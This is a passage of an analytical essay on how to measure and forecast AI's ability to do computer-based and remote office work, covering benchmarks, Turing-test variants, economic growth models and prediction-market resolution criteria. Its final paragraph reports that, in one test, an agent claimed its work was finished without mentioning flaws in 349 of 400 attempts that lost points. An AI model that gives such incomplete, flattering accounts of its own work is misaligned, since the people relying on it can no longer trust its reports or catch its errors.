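His reasons have held up less well. He thought computer use was at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. About a year after he made that comparison, agents were well ahead of the student baseline on short desktop tasks. Their completion rate on the long tasks has roughly doubled since June 2026, although corrections to the test account for some of the increase. Slow feedback and scarce recordings evidently held developers back less than he expected, perhaps because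 practice environments and automatic checkers could make up for them. His 2028 bet is still open and no longer looks especially cautious.

The evidence on learning mostly supports Patel. Agents in Trainee-Bench were weak at applying what they had learned from earlier tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games quickly, but Patel had already accepted that models can learn within a session. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he still argues that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He considers it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

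One reply is that an agent can keep notes and search them, and an employer may not care whether a lesson is in the model or in a file. Notes work for lessons that someone can write down, such as a rule about suppliers' bank accounts, but less well for an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy. A longer trial, such as Mann's three-month contract, would show how much notes help. An agent might, for example, repeat in March a mistake its manager corrected in January.

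### Testing abilities instead of jobs

Another way to find such gaps is to test each mental ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test results.

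The list has ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which fits Patel's complaint. Both models are old now, so their scores illustrate the method better than they indicate what current systems can do.

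The method can help explain an agent's failure on a job. If an agent passed its first week and then forgot the manager's instructions in its second, a low score for memory storage would suggest why. But the method gives very little weight to the skills that distinguish the remote-worker threshold. Moving a pointer is worth 1 per cent of the total score, and natural conversation is only part of a voice item worth 3 per cent.

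The total score can also mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system could score 90 per cent while being unable to store any long-term memories, which they compare to amnesia. Such a system would make a poor accounts clerk, even if it read and calculated well. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a project's entire history each time it works on the project. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail when the relevant history builds up over days or weeks.

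A system that lacks an ability can still pass a job test if it finds a workaround that succeeds. An employer who needs two weeks of invoices processed has no reason to care whether the system used a workaround, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to predict how it would do in a longer or less familiar job.

The ability scores have the opposite limitation, because a system could score 100 per cent without knowing how any particular company works, like a well-educated adult on the first day of a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the scores as a direct predictor of automation.

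### Could a capable system fail?

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. A month earlier, Epoch AI had reported that it would have rejected or sent back all the work that leading models did for it.

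AI can therefore help solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics while failing at office work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models may have been different and the mathematician played a large role. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

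Mathematical results are also easier to verify than office work. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check whether the clerk's reply will satisfy an annoyed supplier. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones.

A system with near-general capability can do most computer work, so it should be able to pass a fair test of that work. It might fail an unfair test that required a realistic face or banned the use of scripts. An AI doesn't need to pass to achieve remarkable things, since the Riemann proof shows that AI can do so without near-general capability.

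#### A modern Moravec's paradox

Su connects the gap between mathematics and computer use to an older surprise in AI. By 1966, programs had proved theorems in logic and beaten strong amateurs at checkers. That summer, Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT asked a group of undergraduates to write a program that could describe the objects in an image, which seemed easier. Programs didn't become good at this until the 2010s.

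The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, but perhaps two million to refine abstract thought. Su saw a modern version in 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but completed only 30 to 60 per cent of mostly simple computer tasks.

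The evolutionary explanation doesn't apply very well to computer use, because people didn't evolve to use spreadsheets. Su gives more practical reasons. Mathematics and programming follow formal rules, but every application has its own vocabulary and order of steps. GitHub has "issues" where Jira has "tickets", and one shop requires a login before payment while another lets customers pay first. People also rely on unstated preferences, such as when to buy the cheap brand, and on unwritten procedures, such as who has to approve a purchase. Amazon's cloud service is so complicated that professionals typically train for months to become certified in it.

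Some of these difficulties have shrunk since Su wrote. GPT-5.4's success on thousands of property portals, for example, suggests that unfamiliar layouts are less of an obstacle than they were. Unstated preferences and unwritten procedures are still a problem, but they would be for a brilliant new employee too, at least for the first few weeks. The remaining paradox is therefore less about seeing and clicking than about learning how a particular workplace works.

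#### Work without a mouse or a face

Su's definition of a computer-use agent focuses on competent action rather than the style of interaction. It covers any system that pursues a user's goals in digital environments, whether through the screen or through typed commands, files and direct connections between programs.

A system that works only in text and code could therefore have very large effects. The Riemann proof is a computer file, and much of AI research is writing code and running experiments. An avatar as convincing as Griffin would add little to this work, which Patel now expects to matter most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects these systems to speed up research so much that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as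 the best human experts in every field.

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could work out how to build AGI. He still thinks current models lack important learning abilities, but he no longer expects their absence to delay superintelligence for long. If his new forecast is right, someone waiting for AI that can serve as a drop-in office worker might not notice the most important change until it was well under way.

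### Is a worker the right comparison?

Some critics think the image of an AI worker is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) objects to treating AI as a separate species or a highly autonomous entity, and compares it with electricity and the internet. Electricity changed almost every job, though it could not do any job alone.

Su objects more specifically that the main value of computer-use agents lies in tasks people never get round to, such as claiming small refunds, appealing insurance decisions and fixing dead links. A wholesaler could have an agent compare every invoice from the past five years with the original order and recover any overcharges. No accounts clerk has time for this, so it probably isn't in the job description, and a test based on the clerk's job would give no credit to an agent that could do it perfectly.

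The comparison also leaves out what a company can do with many copies of the same system. It could run a thousand copies as clerks for one afternoon and none for the rest of the month. Patel expects future systems to be able to combine what all their copies have learned, which no group of employees can do.

These are good reasons not to treat a test score as a forecast of how companies will use AI. Comparing AI with a worker is still useful for measurement, because a whole job requires a combination of skills that separate tasks don't. It also matches economists' question of what would happen if AI could take people's places.

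### If AI could do all remote work

A 2025 analysis by Epoch AI estimates how the US economy would change if all remote work, and only remote work, were automated. Its author had GPT-4o label the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and concluded that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 per cent of occupations. Most occupations therefore include something important that a remote worker can't do, even if it takes up little of the week.

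The analysis uses a standard production function, a formula that relates output to the work that goes into it:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of in-person work, A is the general level of technology, and α is the weight of remote work. The value of ρ comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

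If σ is below 1, remote and in-person work depend heavily on each other, and extra remote work soon becomes less valuable because in-person work is scarce. Similarly, machines made farming far more productive, but people needed only so much food, and agriculture is now 1 or 2 per cent of US GDP. If σ is above 1, the automated sector can take over a growing share of the economy, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

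The author assumes that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person work. GDP then roughly doubles in the pessimistic scenario, where σ is 0.5, and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic one, where σ is 10. Over a decade, annual growth would be more than 7 per cent in the pessimistic scenario and more than 25 per cent in the optimistic one.

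The pessimistic result is easy to check. If 34 per cent of workers are remote and half of them switch to in-person work, the in-person workforce grows from 66 to 83 per cent of the total, or by a factor of about 1.26. With σ at 0.5, in-person work then limits the rise in output to a factor of 1.26 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.9, however many AI workers there are.

#### How easily remote work can replace in-person work

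The author considers the optimistic scenario more likely, partly because the pandemic suggested to them that remote work can easily replace in-person work. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, but GDP fell by only about 9 per cent, and much of that drop may have been due to people leaving the workforce.

This is weak evidence for a high σ. An accountant who takes a spreadsheet home is doing the same task in a different place, and the task could have been remote all along. The author acknowledges this alternative and replies that automation would still have a very large effect, because AI could then take over more of the economy. That is true, but a larger remote share doesn't produce tenfold growth by itself. With σ at 0.5, output could only triple even if half of all work were remote.

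Studies of how easily workers with and without a college education can replace each other provide somewhat better evidence. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, and the true value may be closer to 4 because journals seem to favour low estimates. College-educated work is only a rough stand-in for remote work, but these studies suggest that 0.5 is too pessimistic.

The scenarios also assume that AI can do every remote task and that there are enough computers to run it. Ten billion digital workers would need computing power equivalent to about 250 million H100 AI chips. Epoch AI's fuller model, *GATE* (2025), includes the investment needed to develop and run AI, and adjustment costs. Explosive growth appeared in the model more quickly than Epoch AI expected.

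Other economists consider a wider range of outcomes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Restrepo (2025) considers the long-run effects of AI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, and concludes that wages would converge to the cost of the computing needed to replace a person and labour's share of national income would approach zero.

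#### Ability or organisation

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe.

Patel calls it "cope" to blame AI's limited economic effects so far on slow adoption. He cites Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into the economy almost immediately, so AI with the same abilities should too. AI might even be easier to take on, since it could read a company's entire Slack history in minutes. Patel concludes that if companies aren't employing AI in large numbers, it can't yet do the work.

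He is at least partly right about current systems, and some of the evidence comes from Kapoor and colleagues' own work. When they tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, and better organisation wouldn't have made those papers good enough.

A convincing pass would test the disagreement much better. A drop-in worker is supposed to need little reorganisation, so if ability is the main obstacle, companies should start using such workers in large numbers within months. Kapoor and colleagues would expect adoption to take longer. Even if an AI clerk had passed every test, the wholesaler would have to decide who is responsible if the clerk pays the wrong supplier, and find out whether the auditors will accept accounts that no person has checked.

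## Using the threshold in forecasts

Suppose the owner of the wholesale firm is deciding whether to lease a bigger accounts office. She asks two forecasters whether AI will be able to use a computer as well as a person by the end of 2027. They could agree about AI progress and still give different answers if one is thinking of short desktop tasks and the other of a clerk's whole job. She needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecasting question.

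Forecasting questions that use the threshold have to name the test and the score, and state which systems count, who may run them and what happens if nobody does. These details can decide the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, prediction-market traders have a rude word for someone who loses "an otherwise-prescient bet" on a technicality.

### One claim, four ways to settle it

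A forecaster could settle the claim "AI uses a computer as well as a person" by checking whether an AI (a) scores above the students' 72.36 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, (b) completes half the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with no partial credit, (c) has more than half of its Remote Labor Index projects accepted, or (d) passes an undisclosed two-week job.

| Criterion | First met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Developer's own figure | October 2025 | OSAgent, 76.3% |
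| (a) Official list, any number of attempts | 11 December 2025 | Agent S, 72.6% |
| (a) Official list, one attempt | 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent, 74.5% |
| (a) Official list, one attempt, no separate coding tool | 20 April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4%; Kimi K2.6, 73.1% |
| (b) Half of OSWorld 2.0 | Not met | Best 41.7% on modified tasks, 32.0% otherwise |
| (c) Most of the Remote Labor Index | Not met | Best 15.8% |
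| (d) Undisclosed two-week job | Not met | Apparently never run |

The wording of (a) alone moves the date by six months. The official list, as Yutori reproduces it, doesn't include OSAgent, and Agent S needed ten attempts at each task. The human baseline is uncertain too. If the repairs to the test would have raised the students' score to about 78 per cent, no system on the list beat them until 17 April 2026.

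For (b), the forecaster has to choose a cut-off because the headline results for OSWorld 2.0 don't include a human score. Half the tasks is an arbitrary round number. Systems would have met a cut-off of 20 per cent on the day the test came out, in June 2026. They would also have met a cut-off of 50 per cent that day if the question had said "score" and someone had read that as the partial score. This mistake is easy to make because Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, and the top system on its list has 77.9 per cent.

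The forecaster also has to decide whether to count Anthropic's modified tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent in June. A straight line from there to Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7 per cent on the modified tasks in late November reaches 50 per cent around the end of January 2027. A line to Muse Spark 1.3's 32.0 per cent reaches it around July. Some of the steeper rise comes from the corrections to the test, and progress may not be linear. Even so, the choice of version could easily shift the date by half a year.

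Criterion (c) needs 121 accepted projects out of 240, and Claude Fable 5 had 38, but progress has been fast. In October 2025, judges rejected 39 projects for every one they accepted, and by July 2026 they rejected only about five. If the odds of acceptance kept improving at that rate, judges would accept half the projects, roughly the threshold, in about March 2027. This extrapolation deserves little confidence because it relies on two data points, and the second had the benefit of larger budgets and a reviewing agent.

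The question must also specify who judges the work, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted more than twice as many of Claude Opus 4.8's projects as human judges did. If the criteria allowed automated judging, (c) might resolve Yes long before clients would accept most of the work.

Criterion (d) matches what the owner wants to know, but it may never resolve. Most questions of this kind resolve No if the deadline passes without a test, so the forecast combines two probabilities:

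P(Yes) = P(AI could pass) × P(someone runs the test, given that AI could pass)

If a forecaster thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of being able to pass by the end of 2027, and a 30 per cent chance of being tested if it can, she should put the chance of a pass at 24 per cent. The question's owner could easily mistake this for pessimism about AI. The owner could instead ask for the probability of a pass if someone runs the test, and cancel the question if nobody does. That is better, but organisers will be more willing to pay for a test when they expect an interesting result, so the answer still won't apply to a test held at random.

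### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of computer use is in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It predicted that agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38 for OpenAI's Operator and 70 for "a typical skilled non-expert human".

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that the forecast was accurate but came true a few weeks late. It took "mid-2025" to mean August, and Simular's agent reached 69.9 per cent at the start of October. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) examined the same footnote and concluded that agents were behind schedule. The two disagree partly about which systems count. By the end of August, the best score on the official list was 60.8 per cent, from a system that combined several models with a coding tool. The best general model working without such a system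 scored 43.9 per cent, and the first to pass 65 per cent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026.

Repairing the test also complicated the comparison, because AI 2027 referred to the original version. No simple conversion between the two versions works for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 28 per cent on the original to about 36 per cent on the repaired one, and Operator, which fell from 38 to 31 per cent.

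AI 2027 also predicted that a publicly available model would score 80 per cent in April 2026. Holo3 had 80.4 per cent on the official list that month. However, the prediction was about the leading company's general model, and general models didn't pass 80 per cent on the list until July. Even so, an error of three months is small for a forecast made a year ahead.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario. It put progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, averaged over measures such as computing power, company revenue and benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, agents reached 74.5 per cent by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

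A similar calculation for OSWorld gives a wide range. AI 2027 allowed about five months for agents to reach 65 per cent on the benchmark. Simular's agent took six months, which is 82 per cent of the predicted pace, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took eleven, which is 44 per cent. The authors use the pace of progress to adjust the rest of their scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, but the authors move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. They said from the start that the scenario was faster than their median expectation, so slower progress isn't strong evidence against their views.

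AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a larger forecasting exercise around the end of 2024, when the record OSWorld score was 24.5 per cent. It asked people to predict the best score at the end of 2025, and the median forecast was 60 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first gave the outcome as 66.3 per cent and later corrected it to 72.6, which doubled the error. The corrected figure is Agent S's score with ten attempts. With only one attempt, the best result on the official list was 67.1 per cent, or 62.9 for a single model without an agent system around it.

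The latest estimate on the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* was 71.9 per cent. That is almost exactly right, but only 12 people took part, and they could revise their answers as new results came in.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, mid-2025 | 65% | 60.8% (any system) | 4.2 too high |
| AI 2027, mid-2025 | 65% | 43.9% (general model alone) | 21.1 too high |
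| AI Digest median, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low |
| Metaculus, end of 2025 | 71.9% | 72.6% | 0.7 too low |

The 421 people in AI Digest's survey were unusually bullish about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet most still underestimated how well AI would do on OSWorld. Those who gave high forecasts tended to treat OSWorld as an engineering problem that more effort would solve. Those who gave low ones thought it required skill with images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI thinks the second group overrated this obstacle, so some forecasters misjudged the test as well as AI. Agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people knew that at the time.

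The forecasters did at least judge their uncertainty about OSWorld well. Many gave a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, and 85.8 per cent of the usable ranges did, although this count may predate the correction. They did worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 57.7 per cent of the ranges contained it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue. A good forecasting record on OSWorld is therefore only modest evidence that forecasts of AI's economic effects will be accurate.

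The record is also very short. Even if events of a given kind happen 70 per cent of the time, it takes about 90 resolved questions to show that a forecast of 70 per cent is better than one of 60 per cent. Numerical forecasts such as those for OSWorld give more information per question, because we can measure how far off they were.

### Open questions about Turing tests

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a much stricter test than the five-minute one that GPT-4.5 passed. The conversation lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human participants are experts on how AI systems fail. The judges try hard to unmask the AI, as do the human participants to prove that they are human. The rules permit any format and "a wide variety of media", as long as participants can use natural language. Images, audio and video calls are therefore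 allowed, but a typed test could also settle the question.

In October 2025, the median estimate of 175 forecasters for when an AI would pass a Turing test was 10 May 2029. Eight months earlier, Metaculus had shown 7 February 2029, so the estimate moved three months later while agents went from well below the OSWorld baseline to roughly level with it. Either the forecasters had expected that progress, or they didn't think it had much to do with passing a Turing test. They also gave a one-in-four chance that an AI would pass by 9 November 2026, which apparently didn't happen.

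Similar tests can attract very different forecasts. Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asks about a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025, forecasters put the chance at 85 per cent. The median date for the stricter test implies roughly 55 per cent by the same deadline. Forecasters then gave only a 13 per cent chance that an AI would pass Suleyman's test, which requires turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, by 2030. They evidently thought AI would find it much easier to talk like a person for two hours than to run a profitable business.

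Manifold, a site where people bet play money on such questions, has a market on whether typed conversation will be the main medium when an AI first passes a similar two-hour test. Its rule on media is narrower, allowing participants to send "text, images, and audio files", as in a messaging app. Sending a recording is much easier than speaking live, because the AI can take its time and nobody can interrupt.

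None of these questions requires a live video call, and one that did would need careful wording. Turing expected a machine to fool about 30 per cent of interrogators. If a question required only 30 per cent and set no minimum call length, Griffin's one-minute calls would have resolved it in October 2026, because 48 per cent of participants took Griffin for a person. That result would not be enough if the question required calls of at least five minutes, or required participants to take the machine for a person as often as they did real people in the same calls.

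Traders sometimes ignore such conditions. Manifold's *AGI When?* requires a test of at least two hours, but one trader bought Yes because of GPT-4.5's result in a five-minute test, while acknowledging that it was too short to count.

### Open questions about remote work

Other markets are directly about work. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* settles on the highest official result reported by 31 December 2026. In February, traders expected a score of about 30 per cent and gave it a 22 per cent chance of reaching 50. If the organisers publish nothing more this month, the final figure will be 15.8 per cent, in a range that traders thought only 20 per cent likely. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so traders may have predicted AI's current abilities correctly but misjudged how often the organisers would test new models.

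In March 2026, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* gave 2027 a 65 per cent chance, the highest of any year. It also gave a 2 per cent chance to 2025, which had already ended. Only seven people had traded, so these probabilities are weak evidence.

One market on Manifold defines AGI as Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. Its creator chose this definition to capture human-level intelligence without a body, and asked people not to trade until they had agreed on the wording. They disagreed on many points. The draft definition requires the AI to pass a long adversarial Turing test, but passing isn't enough, because a system might pass and then lose track of its work after a few hours. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. One that is only slower or only more expensive can count if employers would commonly choose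 it over hiring someone.

A commenter proposed a list of criteria drafted by Claude 3.7, which included completing at least 90 per cent of tasks in three kinds of office work with no more supervision than a person needs. The creator wondered whether a simpler rule would do, such as whether employers hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI. These rules could give quite different dates. An employer might accept an AI that gets 70 per cent of invoices right if it costs a twentieth of a clerk's salary and its mistakes are easy to spot, while another might refuse one that gets 95 per cent right because the auditors won't accept it.

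Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* has a looser condition, under which a system counts even if its developer uses it only internally. In 2024, one trader bet No because companies would need years to replace half of all knowledge workers. The trader may well have been right about adoption, but as another pointed out, the rules didn't require companies to replace anyone. Khoja restates these criteria in *AI and Its Consequences* with a probability of 65 per cent.

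### Whether a Turing test comes too late

Critics object that an adversarial Turing test could remain unpassed long after AI has transformed the economy. An expert with two hours needs only one giveaway to identify the AI. It might answer too quickly, know too much law, or miss the rhythm of a joke, and still be able to do a clerk's work. A forecaster who relied on the test would then notice the change late. The test could also lead forecasters to expect the change too early, if a system passed but cost too much to employ or regulators kept it out of most jobs.

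The creator of the Manifold market replied that a fair test should ignore such giveaways. Judges should identify the AI only by something a person can do and it can't. If they caught it because it was too fast or too clever, the creator would reject the result. Another trader asked about an AI that is too honest to claim to be human, and the creator suggested having the people pretend to be machines, so that judges would learn nothing by asking "Are you human?" Organisers could also delay and copy-edit the people's replies.

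This is a good answer to the complaint that the test measures the wrong thing. But the trader thought nobody would ever run anything so elaborate. That seems right, so the market still has the problem of the two-week job. When someone asked what would happen if an AI could pass but nobody had tested it properly, the creator was inclined to wait until something met the criteria.

Economic measures avoid this problem because statisticians collect them anyway. On Metaculus, for example, forecasters predict when annual world energy consumption will exceed its previous record by more than 30 per cent. Such a jump would be hard to miss or fake, but it would come far too late for the owner of the wholesale firm, who has to decide about the lease before AI changes the economy.

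### What makes a milestone useful

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes the general difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and by then it may be too late to act. The paper recommends a portfolio of questions whose strengths and weaknesses offset each other. For computer use, four properties seem especially important.

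A milestone should give early warning, so systems need to be some distance below it when forecasting begins. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a benchmark that gave no warning, because three models scored 98 per cent before it was published. It has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents see only as screenshots. Most of the points that the leading models lost came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair way to separate the best models. A score of 50 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 is a better milestone for now, because agents are close enough to show a trend but haven't reached it.

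The threshold should also be hard to meet by tuning a model for it, unlike criterion (a), which the small specialist model Holo3 met. Keeping the tasks secret helps, as does requiring the same system to pass several unrelated tests. A Metaculus question on AGI sets several such tests and also requires the system to explain how it did the work, to discourage developers from combining a specialist for each part.

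Judges need to agree about whether a system has reached the milestone, especially when it is near the cut-off. The Remote Labor Index's judges rarely disagreed in the first round, but almost all the AI's work failed. If half of it passed, many more projects would be borderline. Nobody will know how reliable the judges are at a 50 per cent pass rate until systems get closer to it. A forecasting question about whether AI can pass a majority of projects should therefore require a margin, such as 55 per cent, or specify who decides a close result.

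Finally, the forecaster should state the link between the milestone and the outcome that matters. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will complete half of OSWorld 2.0 by March. If it does, she puts the chance that she won't need another clerk in 2028 at 60 per cent, and otherwise at 10 per cent. Her estimate today is

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

In March her estimate will move to 60 or 10 per cent, which could well change her decision about the lease. If another milestone would move it to 32 or 29 per cent, she could ignore the result, however much publicity it received. A new record on OSWorld-Verified is probably a milestone of this second kind.

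Writing such numbers down in advance also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A mid-2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions similarly lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. The owner's list might include how often agents fail to mention flaws in their work. In Artificial Analysis's test, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points. If that share stayed high, she might still need a clerk to check the invoices even after AI had passed the halfway mark.
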